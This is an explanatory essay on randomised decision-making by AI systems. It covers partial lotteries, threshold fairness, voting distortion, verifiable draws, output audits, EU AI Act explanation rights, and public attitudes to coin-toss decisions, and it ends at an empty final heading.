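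When claims are unequal, a lottery usually gives some places to people who are less likely to do well. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery. With 1,000 applicants and 100 places, the top 50 would get places directly, the next 100 would enter a weighted lottery for the other 50 places, and the remaining 850 would get nothing. They simulated several decision-makers who each had enough places for half of the same group of people and slightly different estimates of those people's claims. When most people's claims were near the average, which is a common pattern, and there were more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery that lowered the expected success rate of those selected by 2% halved the exclusion rate.

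Jain and colleagues also used census data on 196,604 people in California. They treated a loan as the scarce good and an income above $50,000 as the basis of a person's claim to it, and trained models to predict income from age, education and similar facts. The partial lottery reduced accuracy by up to 5%. A second method, which held a lottery only where the predictions were unstable, reduced it by about 2% or less. For this method, they trained 11 models on different samples of the data and gave loans directly to people whom every model ranked high enough. Everyone else entered a lottery weighted by the share of models that ranked them high enough.

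These results probably overstate the benefit in practice. The simulated decision-makers were near-copies of one another, so without a lottery they rejected almost the same people. Real employers differ more, so a lottery would have less exclusion to remove. Still, the census results suggest that lotteries have little downside when they cover only cases that the models can't reliably separate.

### People just below the cut-off

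Many automated decisions use a threshold, such as a minimum credit score of 620 for a mortgage. Someone with a score of 619 may be as likely to repay as someone with 621. In *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, Vredenburgh (2025) objects to thresholds even when the scores are accurate. If people just below the line have a slightly weaker claim than those just above it, they should have a slightly smaller chance, but a threshold gives them none. On this view, a threshold is fair only if everyone above it has an equally strong claim and everyone below it has no claim. She therefore prefers weighted lotteries, though she accepts that other considerations, such as total welfare, can outweigh this concern for fairness.

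Vredenburgh's main opponents hold the more common view that lotteries should only break ties. One of them, Brad Hooker, asks us to imagine that one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger. Giving the second person even a 1 in 1,000 chance of the medicine seems too much. Vredenburgh replies that this intuition comes from thinking about a single decision. She describes a patient with moderate kidney disease in a country where kidneys are scarce and every hospital gives priority to severe cases. The patient has a real claim to a kidney but will never have a chance of getting one, however many become available.

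She adds that the rules for ranking people's claims are partly arbitrary. Doctors could classify the severity of kidney disease in several equally reasonable ways, and a patient who always loses under one might sometimes win under another, so that patient has a reason to reject a rule that always favours the strongest claim. An equal lottery would give too little weight to the strongest claims, because the people who have them have relied on public rules that gave them priority. A weighted lottery partly meets both concerns by giving everyone a chance and giving people with stronger claims a better one.

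The argument works well for people near a threshold, where a different but equally good rule could have reversed the result. It doesn't help the person with the injured finger, because no reasonable rule would prioritise saving a finger over saving a life. A partial lottery fits the argument better than a full one because it leaves the clearest cases out of the draw.

Vredenburgh also considers Tim Henning's objection that other arbitrary methods, such as choosing the person whose name comes first alphabetically, are as fair as a lottery. She concedes that this may be true when claims are equal, but replies that when claims differ, such methods won't give people chances that match the strength of their claims. Even between equal claims, repetition gives a further reason to prefer a lottery, because if every decision-maker used the alphabet, people called Zhang would lose almost every time.

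### From scarce goods to an AI system's answers

These arguments concern jobs, loans and medical treatment. Vredenburgh limits hers to systems that predict or classify, and excludes those that generate language. And an answer that affects only the person who asked for it isn't scarce.

Creel and Hellman say that systemic exclusion is worse when it is more complete and when what is at stake is more important. A default style of answer is a minor matter by both standards, because someone who wants a verdict can usually get one by asking, and loses little if they don't get one. Their argument alone therefore gives an AI company almost no reason to randomise such a default, so the case for doing so must rest mainly on reducing distortion.

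The argument is stronger when an AI system decides who gets something. If employers ask the same language model to rank applicants, it can exclude the same people everywhere, just as the hiring programs do. The argument is harder to apply to refusals. Suppose a nurse asks which dose of a painkiller is dangerous, and the system refuses because its estimate of the risk is just above a threshold. Other companies' systems may also refuse if their developers used similar data. The nurse would then face systemic exclusion from useful information, but a lottery would be a bad remedy because people with harmful intentions could keep asking until the system complied. Letting nurses prove their profession would allow the system to answer them without answering everyone else.

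Even when goods are scarce, allocating them by lottery can reduce the benefit they provide. *Fair by chance* (2026) argues that when an algorithm estimates how likely patients are to benefit from a therapy, each patient's chance of getting it should match that estimate. Suppose there is one dose, and two patients have an 80% and a 20% chance of responding. If their chances of getting the dose match these figures, it has a 68% chance of working (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% if the first patient always gets it. The article accepts that its proposal may not direct the therapy to those who would respond best. Many people would not accept this. In the experiment described in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, participants let chance decide which patient to ventilate in only 20.3% of pairs.

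### When one vote changes the result

Majority voting also has a threshold, so if a vote is split 51–49, two people changing their minds can reverse the result for everyone. Two nearly identical groups can therefore get completely different treatment, which is hard to justify if like cases deserve like treatment.

Sakaue, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity and Differential Privacy in Metric Voting with Distortion below Three*, prove that no deterministic rule with a finite limit on its distortion can avoid such jumps in the metric setting, where costs are distances. If everyone prefers option a to option b, such a rule must select a, because everyone might be located exactly at a, where the cost is zero. For the same reason, it must select b if everyone prefers b. If people switch from a to b one at a time, the rule's choice must therefore change at some point, and a single person's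 switch will change the result for everyone.

A lottery's probabilities can instead change gradually as people's preferences change. Random dictatorship, which adopts a randomly chosen person's favourite, shifts the probabilities by one percentage point when one of 100 people switches favourite. But a maximal lottery between two options changes as abruptly as an ordinary majority vote.

Sakaue and colleagues use a stricter measure of stability than the change in the odds. They remove one person, multiply the probability that moves between options by the distance it moves, and divide by the lowest average distance from people to any one option. Random dictatorship does badly on this measure. Suppose 99 people are at a and one is at b, a distance of 1 away. Removing the person at b moves only 1% of the probability, but the average distance to a was only 0.01, so the change is as large as the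 lowest possible average distance.

They then construct a lottery that is stable by this measure. With m options and n people, removing one person changes the result by at most a constant times (log m + 1)/n, and the rule's distortion stays below 3, the best any deterministic rule can achieve. A variant also protects privacy, because the option it draws reveals little about how any one person voted. Deterministic rules with finite distortion can't guarantee this.

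Nobody can run this lottery at present, because it chooses among lists of options that, by the researchers' cautious estimate, would need at least a billion entries each. If there are only two options, a company that wants its system's behaviour to change gradually as opinions change could choose each option with a probability equal to its share of the vote. With two options, this rule comes close to the lowest possible distortion under unit-sum utilities. Each user would still get either a survey or a verdict, but one person's change of mind would no longer switch the answer for everyone.

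## Can a randomised decision be explained, checked and contested?

Anyone who doubts a decision made by a fixed rule can check it by running the rule again on the same reports. Rerunning a lottery may produce a different option even if nobody has done anything wrong, which makes it harder to hold a company to account.

Suppose an AI system drafts letters to the council for many residents' groups. When a group's members disagree about tone, the system writes a firm letter with probability 0.70 and a conciliatory one with probability 0.30. A resident who wanted a firm letter and got a conciliatory one could demand a reason for the result, a way to reproduce it, evidence that nobody rigged the draw, and the name of whoever is responsible if the letter does harm.

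### Reasons for a lottery and reasons for a result

The company's reasons for holding a lottery don't explain why this draw produced a conciliatory letter. If the letter were conciliatory for a reason, such as the complaint being minor, the result would not have been random.

*Explainable and Efficient Randomized Voting Rules* (Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes outcome explanations, which say why an option won in one case, from procedural explanations, which describe how the rule works in every case. It prefers procedural explanations, partly because an organisation can invent an outcome explanation afterwards to hide a bias. A language model might also invent one, without any intent to deceive. If asked why it wrote a conciliatory letter, it could list good reasons for being conciliatory, even though this group got that letter because of a random draw. The system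 should therefore answer such questions from the record of the draw.

Explaining the procedure can replace explaining the outcome only for the part of a decision that chance settled. The Swiss National Science Foundation's method for awarding grants, which Goldberg and colleagues describe, clearly separates decisions made by lot from those made on estimated quality. The foundation estimates a range for each proposal's quality and sets a provisional funding line at the estimated quality of the last proposal it can afford. It funds proposals whose whole range is above the line, rejects those whose whole range is below it, and draws lots among the rest.

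An applicant whom the foundation rejects outright needs to know why the proposal scored badly, which the lottery doesn't explain. An applicant who loses the draw can still ask why the proposal's range crossed the line. Similarly, a resident can ask why the draw included only two letters, how the members' rankings led to 0.70, and why the company didn't look for a compromise. These questions have ordinary answers, which the resident can dispute.

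### How simple can the lottery be?

Residents can dispute the odds only if they understand how the company calculated them. The stable lottery rule has the lowest possible order of distortion under unit-sum utilities, but explaining it requires the minimax theorem. Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues study how much of this benefit remains under rules that a company could describe in two sentences.

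Their rules start from a points system. Under Borda, for example, each person gives no points to their last choice, one to the next, and so on upwards. The company then either makes each option's probability proportional to its points or gives the three highest-scoring options an equal chance. With m options and unit-sum utilities, the worst-case distortion grows as follows:

| Method | Order of distortion |
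|---|---|
| Best deterministic rule | m² |
| Random dictatorship | m^1.5 |
| Odds proportional to Borda points | m^1.25 |
| Equal chances for every option | m |
| Equal chances for a shortlist (best rule found) | m^0.8 |
| Odds proportional to harmonic points (1, 1/2, 1/3 …) | √(m log m) |
| Best lottery | √m |

A lottery can be simple but perform poorly. Random dictatorship and Borda points both have a worse guarantee than ignoring everyone's rankings. Harmonic points are just as easy to explain, and their guarantee is close to the best lottery's. A company can describe the harmonic rule without mentioning points. With four options, the system picks one person at random and uses their first choice 48% of the time, their second 24%, their third 16% and their last 12%. This accurate description also shows residents what they might dislike about the rule, since few people would expect a system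 to use someone's last choice on purpose.

Shortlists are easier to understand, but they lead to higher distortion. With m options, no rule that gives equal chances to the options on a shortlist can have a distortion below order m^(2/3). The best such rule the researchers found needs a shortlist of about m^0.8 options, or roughly 40 out of 100. If the company shortlists the three options with the most Borda or harmonic points, the distortion has no upper limit.

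Short lists did much better in simulations with 100 people and between 5 and 50 options. The best list had at most five options unless the rankings were close to random. In almost every setting, random dictatorship also beat all four deterministic rules tested. However, Ebadian and colleagues simulated only the rankings and still assumed the worst utilities that fitted them, which favours lotteries. Armstrong and Mattei drew the utilities at random too, and found that deterministic rules did better. The 2023 experiments also didn't test whether people find the explanations satisfactory, which the researchers say would probably require user studies.

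No deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3 in the metric setting. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an equal-chance draw from a list of fixed length can guarantee this, however many people and options there are. The list may repeat an option, so seven entries for the firm letter and three for the conciliatory one give odds of 70 to 30. The proof that a suitable list exists uses samples from a maximal lottery and from a stable lottery over a narrower set of options, and shows that a fixed number of samples can replace each full lottery.

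The improvement on 3 is slight, and the researchers call the list "quite large". The sample parameters in their proof imply about 10^33 entries, before any constant factor. A company choosing among four letters already has a short list of options, so the theorem doesn't help it much.

The researchers conjecture that two options are enough. *Two Observations on Metric Distortion and Condorcet Winning Sets* (Peters, 2026) shows that such a pair can beat a distortion of 3 by a clear margin only if no outside option is preferred to both members by an overwhelming majority. Suppose 95% of people prefer some third option to both. Everyone might be at distance 1 from the third option, while the 95% are at distance 3 from both members of the pair and the others are at least 1 away. The average distance to the drawn option is then at least 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.9, compared with 1 for the third option.

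Peters notes that a simple method for finding such a pair would solve an open problem. A company might thus publish two options that everybody understands without being able to explain simply how it found them. Residents could at least count the rankings themselves to check whether nearly everyone preferred some omitted letter to both.

### Making a draw that others can recompute

Publishing the software's code does not make a lottery checkable. If the code asks the computer for a new random number each time, nobody outside the company can tell whether they ran it once or kept running it until they liked the result.

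Being able to check a draw matters even when the organisers are honest. The US Diversity Visa Lottery offers about 50,000 visas a year, and some applicants suspect the government of favouritism. Winners may face reprisals from people who assume they won by secretly working for the United States. A draw that outsiders could check would protect winners and reassure losers. It could also expose mistakes, such as the programming errors that led the government to announce incorrect results in the 2012 lottery.

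Software can calculate all its random choices from one recorded number, called a seed, and anyone who has the seed can reproduce the result. But the company might choose a seed that suits it. Suppose it wants the conciliatory letter in five particular cases. A random seed produces this result with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, so the company would need to try about 400 seeds on average, which a computer can do almost instantly.

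The following procedure prevents this:

1. Before any case arrives, the company publishes the options, the rule for setting the odds and the way it converts numbers into options. For odds of 70 to 30, the numbers 00 to 69 mean a firm letter, and 70 to 99 mean a conciliatory one.
2. The company picks a secret number and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it. This works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the number from the commitment, and the company can't replace it later.
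3. When a residents' group asks for a letter, the company records the odds and gives the case a label that it can't alter, such as the group's registration number and the subject. It also names a future time at which a public source will release a random value. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one such source.
4. When the value appears, the software combines it with the secret number and the case label. A published formula converts the combination into a number from 00 to 99. If that number is 83, the group gets a conciliatory letter.
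5. The company logs the odds, the label, the public value, the result and the letter. It publishes a commitment to the log so that it can't rewrite the entries.
6. At the end of the month, the company reveals the secret number, and anyone with access to the log can repeat the calculation.

The company must commit to its secret number before the public value exists, so it can't try different seeds and pick one that gives the result it wants. Because users don't know the secret number, they can't make up a label that gets them the result they want. No result is determined until the public value appears, which a secret key alone would not ensure. An overseer should treat it as a breach if the company refuses to reveal its number or leaves a case out of the log.

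A chatbot user may not want to wait for a public value. The user's device could instead supply a random number after the company has committed to its own. If the system accepts only one number per case, neither side can control the result.

People may also distrust the public source. NIST once standardised a random number generator that very likely contained a back door for the US National Security Agency. Physical draws can be biased too, as in the 1969 US draft lottery, which favoured birthdays in some months over others. Combining values from several independent sources reduces the risk, because the result is unpredictable as long as one value is unpredictable and nobody can adjust the others after seeing it.

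Checking the odds may require the members' rankings, which they may want to keep private. A zero-knowledge proof lets the company show that it applied the published rule to the recorded rankings without revealing them.

### When a language model carries out the result

Recomputing the draw proves only which instruction the software selected. A language model might still write a stern letter when instructed to write a conciliatory one. Running the model again may produce different words, because its output is partly random and the company may have updated the model since. The company should therefore store the original text. No calculation can determine whether that text is conciliatory, so somebody has to read it and judge.

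The problem is worse if the model also interprets what the members want or decides which disagreements go to a lottery. A mistake at that stage makes the odds wrong before the draw begins, even if the seed is sound. A company can partly address this by preparing both letters in advance and having ordinary software select one, so that the members can inspect both texts before the draw. This suits a joint letter, but it would be slow and expensive for everyday questions.

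### What an audit of the outputs can prove

An auditor who sees only the letters can compare the share of firm ones with the published probability of 0.70. Suppose the auditor finds a share of 0.74:

| Number of draws | Standard error (percentage points) | Chance that honest draws miss by at least 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | about 45% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | less than 1% |

A 74% share of firm letters is weak evidence of rigging after 100 draws. After 1,000, it is strong evidence that something is wrong, though not necessarily with the draw. The share would also be about 74% if the model wrote a firm letter in 13% of the cases where the software had selected a conciliatory one, or if an auditor misread 13% of the conciliatory letters as firm. If the log shows that 70% of the instructions were for firm letters, the auditor should look for the fault in the model's writing or in the labelling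 of the letters.

If each draw covers 20 letters for one group, 1,000 letters come from only 50 draws, and the standard error is 6.5 percentage points. When the probabilities differ between cases, the auditor can add them up to get the expected number of firm letters. For example, 100 cases at 0.9 and 100 at 0.5 should produce about 140 firm letters, with a standard error of about six.

A correct overall share can hide favouritism. If tenants' groups get firm letters 80% of the time and homeowners' groups 60%, the overall share is still 70% when there are equal numbers of each. With 500 draws for each kind of group, the 20-point gap is about seven standard errors, so an auditor who compares them will notice it. But checking many groups produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 groups and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, there is a 64% chance of flagging at least one even if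 every draw was made correctly. The auditor should use a stricter threshold or retest any flagged group on new cases.

Statistics can't catch a company that fixes only a few important results. Changing five draws in 1,000 moves the share by at most half a percentage point, well within the normal variation. Nor can any single letter prove a breach, because a conciliatory letter is consistent with the published odds, and would be even if its probability were 1%. (An option with probability zero would be an exception.)

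A single log entry, however, can prove that the company did not follow its own procedure, for example if the formula gives 83 and the log records a firm letter. Recomputing the numbers can therefore catch the few rigged results that statistical tests miss, while the tests can detect when a model isn't following its instructions.

### Who answers for a bad result?

The company chose the options and the odds, so it should answer for each option in the draw as if it had chosen that option outright. If a letter contains a false accusation against a neighbour, the company can't excuse it by saying the letter had only a 30% chance of selection. But if both letters were reasonable and the conciliatory one failed to persuade the council, the company has done no worse than an adviser whose sensible advice didn't work.

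Cai and colleagues prove that, in the metric setting, any option that a maximal lottery might draw has a total cost less than 8.124 times the lowest possible. This limit is loose and would not excuse a harmful letter, but it means the lottery can't draw an arbitrarily bad option.

Different complaints require different evidence and remedies:

| Complaint | Evidence | Who should answer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
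| No group should get a letter like this | List of permitted letters | Whoever approved the list | Withdraw the letter and remove the option |
| The odds were wrong | Members' rankings and the calculation | Whoever set the odds | Correct the odds but keep the random number |
| Somebody rigged the draw | Commitments, public value and log | Whoever ran the draw | Draw again under outside supervision |
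| The letter doesn't match the draw | Recorded instruction and letter | Whoever supplied the model | Rewrite the letter to the same instruction |

If the company keeps the random number, it can check whether a mistake in the odds changed the result. Suppose it miscounted the rankings, and the firm letter should have had a probability of 0.50, with the numbers 00 to 49 assigned to it. A group that drew 83 would have got the conciliatory letter anyway. A group that drew 62 got the firm letter but should have got the conciliatory one, so the company should replace it. Offering a new draw instead would reward people for complaining, since only the losers would ask for one.

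Responsibility may also be split between organisations. If a housing association uses another company's model to write letters, the association deals with the residents, but the supplier may hold the log. The two need to agree beforehand who will keep the records and who will explain them.

### What EU law requires

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to all but one category of the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those for employment, education and access to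 essential services.

An employer that used AI to choose a pool of applicants and then drew lots among them could therefore owe an explanation to those who lost, although the article does not mention lotteries. The employer could explain the system's role by describing the procedure. The main elements of the decision would presumably include why the applicant entered the pool, what the odds were and that the final choice was random. Telling the applicant that "the algorithm" chose somebody else would probably not be enough.

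It is less clear whether this right already has practical force. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, but that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The right to explanation appears to have applied since that August date, because the guide *EU AI Act Article 86* places it in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections.

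However, the postponed sections contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An employer could argue that, until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk and nobody can use Article 86. Someone who loses a hiring lottery before December 2027 therefore can't be sure of getting an explanation under this article.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, offers a separate route. Its Article 22 covers significant decisions that software makes alone, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person takes part. Where the GDPR permits such decisions, it generally lets the affected person ask for human review and contest the result. A reviewer of a lottery can correct the facts, the odds or the list of people in the draw. But replacing the result whenever a loser objected would favour people who appeal and make the published odds inaccurate.

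Most of an AI system's everyday answers, including those about basic income, fall outside these rules. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that Article 50 of the AI Act, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026 to products that talk to users, whether or not they are high-risk. Article 50 requires companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, but not to disclose that a lottery shaped its answer or to publish the odds.

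## Would people accept such a lottery, and who could authorise it?

A company can legally run a lottery over most everyday AI answers without telling anyone, so whether people would accept it is a separate question. Researchers have mostly asked people about coin tosses in hospitals. Many liked the idea of an equal chance but rejected tossing a coin to decide.

### Why people who see a tie still refuse the coin

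*Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) describes ten experiments, mostly with students in the Netherlands. In the first, 119 students read about a woman of 69 and a man of 32 who both need the only free intensive care unit after a car crash. The man caused the crash but has more years ahead of him. Some students judged whose case was stronger, and others chose what to do. Later experiments used less serious decisions.

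| Decision | Judged the arguments equally strong | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care after a crash | 59% | 17% |
| A donated kidney | 53% | 26% |
| First place in a list of two authors | 42% | 30% |
| A play or a concert | 42% | 52% |

When lives were at stake, far more students judged the options equal than were willing to flip a coin to choose between them. For the two minor decisions, the gaps were small enough to be due to chance.

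People were still reluctant to use a coin when asked about fairness. In a version of the crash story that asked for the fairest action, 76% judged the arguments equally fair, but only 36% chose the coin. Students ranked the coin as the fairest of four random methods, which included having a nurse draw a name. They seem to have thought it unfair to decide who lives by tossing a coin, even though they considered it a fair way to randomise.

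The third choice was described in three ways, all of which fit a coin toss, and the wording mattered a great deal. When the choice was to "toss a coin", 30% took it, compared with 67% when it was to use a random device and 78% when it was to give both victims an equal chance.

Two changes made the coin more acceptable. Stressing that the two doctors would not give way raised the coin's share from 23% to 48%. In the kidney story, students rated the coin 3.7 out of 10 when the doctor knew neither patient, but 5.5 when one was the doctor's distant relative. When users ask an AI company's system about AI regulation, the company has a stake in the answer, much as the doctor has a stake when a relative needs the kidney.

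The reluctance isn't limited to students. Keren and Teigen cite a large representative Swiss survey, published in 1997, in which only 26% of people found a lottery acceptable for choosing where to store nuclear waste. More people found negotiation or a decision by foreign experts acceptable.

### When a machine makes the draw

People were more willing to randomise in the experiments reported in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021). Students earned an average of €8.70 for a tedious task. One member of each group of four then had to make either one particular member or the other two lose their earnings, or let a computer choose between these outcomes with equal probability. Of the 50 people who made this decision with real money, 48% made the one person lose their earnings and 46% let the computer choose. Among another 52 who knew that nobody would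 lose anything, the figures were 56% and 35%. With samples this small, the difference between the real and hypothetical results could easily be due to chance.

The instructions told students they would see who lost, so those who randomised weren't doing it to avoid learning what they had done. In a second study, 72 other students divided points according to how moral they thought each choice was. Half gave the most points to the person who randomised, and 46% to the person who took one member's earnings. A third study asked 761 people how a self-driving car should react in an accident or how an algorithm should share medical resources among hospitals during a shortage. The researchers report that many people in both Germany and the United States preferred a random choice.

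The people who randomised were giving up welfare, so these results are less encouraging for an AI lottery than they look. Taking one person's earnings costs the group one share, while the random choice costs 1.5 shares on average. People apparently accepted the extra loss to avoid singling anybody out. A lottery meant to reduce distortion is instead justified because the total welfare it guarantees is higher.

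Another survey from 2021 asked 207 people, including Australian teachers and American graduates, about random choices by machines. Fewer than 13% of the Americans thought a human alone would be best at picking a passenger to remove from a flight. For picking which pedestrian a car should harm, respondents leaned towards involving both people and computers. But the questions asked who would provide better randomness, which assumes the choice should be random, so the answers don't show whether people want a draw at all.

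Attitudes to AI decisions also depend on factors unrelated to randomness. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) found that people judged risk assessments less fair when an algorithm made them than when an equally accurate and equally biased human did. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a YouGov survey of 11,000 people in eight European countries, in which people who had been led to think about human failings found AI decisions less problematic. A company could therefore get a more favourable answer about its lottery by asking about human bias first.

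None of this research covers an AI system that varies its behaviour to raise total welfare. In the experiments on randomising, participants considered a single decision and knew who would lose out under each option. Nobody told them that one side might care much more than the other, that the decision-maker couldn't find out which side, and that a lottery would limit the damage from guessing wrong. In a useful study, researchers would show people two real answers to a contested question, describe a lottery between them in concrete terms, and let people choose between the majority's answer, a compromise and the lottery. They would ask again after some participants had lost.

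### Silence, disclosure and approval

A company doesn't gain the right to run a lottery by guessing, even correctly, that most people would accept it. It could run the lottery without telling anyone, announce it, or ask the people affected to approve it.

An undisclosed lottery would replace one unexamined choice with another, though a company could defend it by saying that it already makes choices of this kind. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) uses the term "alignment discretion" for annotators' freedom to decide which response is better when a developer's principles conflict or are unclear. It warns of "alignment-washing", in which the training process creates a false impression of ethical compliance. Halpern and colleagues likewise observe that fitting one score to conflicting judgements settles trade-offs between people's values and hides how they were settled.

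But keeping quiet about how the system chooses its answers does more harm when the choice is random. Someone who gets a clear answer on basic income will assume that everyone gets the same one, though a colleague may be told something different. If they find out, they won't know whether the difference comes from a lottery or a fault. The company also loses its best response to people whose view wasn't drawn, because it can't tell them that they had a fair chance without admitting that it held a lottery.

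Announcing the lottery lets users plan for it, switch it off or choose another product. But the announcement has to be concrete. Keren and Teigen's results suggest that a promise to give each point of view an equal chance could win far more support than a plain statement that the system picks at random, even if both describe the same software. A fair notice might read: "On this topic, the system picks one of two styles of answer at random. Other users may get the other style."

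Disclosing the lottery to users doesn't help the other people it affects. A neighbour who is the subject of an AI-written letter can't change the settings, and neither can a job applicant when the employer bought the software. For decisions that affect these people, the company needs some authority besides its customers' acceptance.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel has developed one account of where such authority could come from. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, rather than to discover which moral principles are true. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) treats alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims. It rejects two common targets for AI systems, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless",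 because both give too little guidance when a decision affects several parties and too little weight to the need to justify what the system does. It argues that AI systems should instead follow whatever principles come out of a fair process.

Low distortion is a weaker argument for a lottery than it first appears. People dispute whether maximising total utility is the right aim, and low distortion can't justify a policy to somebody who rejects it. But a fixed default needs the same justification, and being fixed doesn't provide it. A fair process could endorse either a lottery or a fixed default. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk that builds on Gabriel's earlier work, goes further, using Broome's theory of fairness to argue that respecting claims in proportion to their strength is a reason to add randomness to algorithmic decisions.

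*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes how a company might seek approval by taking principles from representative samples of society or from the communities most affected. It adds that the right principles may vary with the activity and local customs. A panel's approval of a lottery for tutoring styles would therefore not extend to one for hiring.

Companies can't treat the preference data they already collect as approval for a lottery. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), from the philosophy research group MINT, summarises Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov's argument that crowdsourcing, RLHF and written constitutions for AI all fail to make morally controversial outputs politically legitimate. A lottery calculated from the same data would have the same problem, because an annotator who says that one response is better than another hasn't agreed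 to any method of combining that judgement with other people's. A company could separately ask the people affected by the results whether they accept the method.

### Lottery voting and the majority's objection

Some political theorists have defended lotteries as a form of democracy. In 1984 the legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar proposed that each electoral district choose its representative by drawing one ballot at random. A party with 30% of the vote in each of 100 districts would win about 30 seats under this system, but none under majority rule. The philosopher Ben Saunders argued in 2010 that democracy requires political equality but not majority rule, and that lottery voting provides equality because every voter has the same chance of casting the deciding ballot. Economists call this rule random dictatorship when it is used for a single decision.

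Defenders of majority rule can reply that it gives more people what they want. In a 70–30 vote, the majority's option satisfies 70 people, while lottery voting satisfies 58 on average (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30). They can also cite Kenneth May's 1952 theorem, which shows that with two options, majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, always turns the same votes into the same result, and lets a single change of mind break a tie. Lottery voting fails the third condition because the votes determine only each option's chance of winning. Its defenders can accept the proof but deny that equality between voters requires a fixed result.

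The first reply creates a practical problem for a company seeking approval. Suppose a panel has to choose one voting method for many votes that it expects to split 70–30. A typical member, who is in the majority 70% of the time, gets their way in 70% of votes under majority rule and 58% under lottery voting. Someone who is always in the minority never gets their way under majority rule, but does in 30% of votes under lottery voting. If members vote in their own interest, the panel will probably reject the lottery, outvoting the people with the strongest complaint about majority rule. The company should therefore check how the lottery is received among groups that usually lose, as well as overall.

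Saunders's argument for lottery voting also supports only one set of odds, in which each option's probability equals its share of first choices. A company that instead uses the odds with the lowest distortion can't rely on that argument.

### Which options may enter the draw?

Amar's scheme could elect anyone whose name is on a ballot. An AI system that chose at random from everything people rank would sometimes do things that nobody could defend. If 1% of people rank an abusive answer first, random dictatorship over a million conversations produces it about 10,000 times. Some rules can select options with even less support. With four options, the harmonic rule has an 18.5% chance of selecting one that everybody ranks last, mostly because it sometimes picks uniformly at random.

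The obvious limit is to include only options that would be permissible if the system always chose them, because a false or abusive answer is still unacceptable when it is rare. Somebody still has to decide which options are permissible.

A lottery can be unacceptable even when every option in it is permissible. Keren and Teigen recount the case of a New York judge who tossed a coin to decide whether to jail a defendant for 20 or 30 days. Critics objected to his method rather than his decision, and the authorities censured him. The defendant had a claim to the judge's assessment of his case, which a coin toss can't provide. An AI system should therefore use a lottery only when nobody has a claim to a particular option or to a decision on the merits.

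Whoever writes the list of options can also change the odds. Halpern and colleagues explain that language models often produce near-copies of the same answer, which can distort the scores that developers learn from comparisons. Near-copies can distort lotteries too. Suppose 100 people are evenly split between a survey and a verdict, so the harmonic rule gives each option a probability of 50%. If the company adds two paraphrases of the verdict, and everyone ranks the three versions next to each other, the survey's probability falls to 27.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. The company should merge near-copies, publish the list before anyone ranks it, and let people propose missing options.

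### The tone of an answer

If the survey and the verdict on basic income rest on the same assessment of the evidence, a user who gets the less welcome one has little at stake and can ask for the other in a follow-up message. This case is closest to the choice between a play and a concert, where about half of Keren and Teigen's students accepted a coin toss.

The system could also give a compromise answer, such as a survey that ends with one sentence on which side it rates as stronger. Ordinary RLHF may already favour such answers. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule tends to select a response that no group strongly objects to, and that its critics think this favours bland options over distinctive ones.

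Rankings don't show how much people like the compromise, but the company could ask them whether they would rather have the compromise every time or an even chance of their favourite and the other style. Someone who gets nothing from the other style should choose the gamble only if the compromise is worth less than half as much to them as their favourite. Nobody has to compare one person's utility with another's to interpret the answer.

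The company has no good reason to hold a lottery if nearly everyone chooses the compromise. If nearly everyone chooses the lottery instead, that choice is much closer to consent than a set of rankings is. A clear notice and a setting that lets users choose their own style should then be enough to authorise the lottery, since each user can leave it without losing anything.

### Places in a public nursery

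Suppose a city has 40 free nursery places and 100 applicant families, and uses an AI system to help allocate them. A parent without a place may have to give up a job. The family can apply again next year, but that doesn't make up for the year they missed. Splitting places into half-days would serve up to 80 families, though half a day may be useless to a parent who works full time.

The main reason for a lottery here is that any assessment of need will leave some families too close to separate. Hidden differences in how strongly families want a place are a poor reason, because every family wants one and the city can ask about income, working hours and disability to judge who needs it most. The city might give 20 places to the clearest cases and hold a draw for the other 20 among the next 50 families, each with a 40% chance. If the losers can enter an identical draw the following year, a family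 willing to try twice has a 64% chance overall of getting a place.

The evidence on kidneys and nuclear waste suggests that many people would dislike even this lottery. They might dislike it less if they suspected officials of favouritism, as with the doctor who was related to a patient. The city should also explain that it decided most of the result by need, and used the draw only for cases it couldn't tell apart.

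The elected council has the authority to introduce such a draw, because it answers to the families and can change the rule. The company that supplies the software does not have that authority, whatever its terms of service say. The council should approve the draw before applications open, when few people know whether they would gain from it.

### Refusing an appeal

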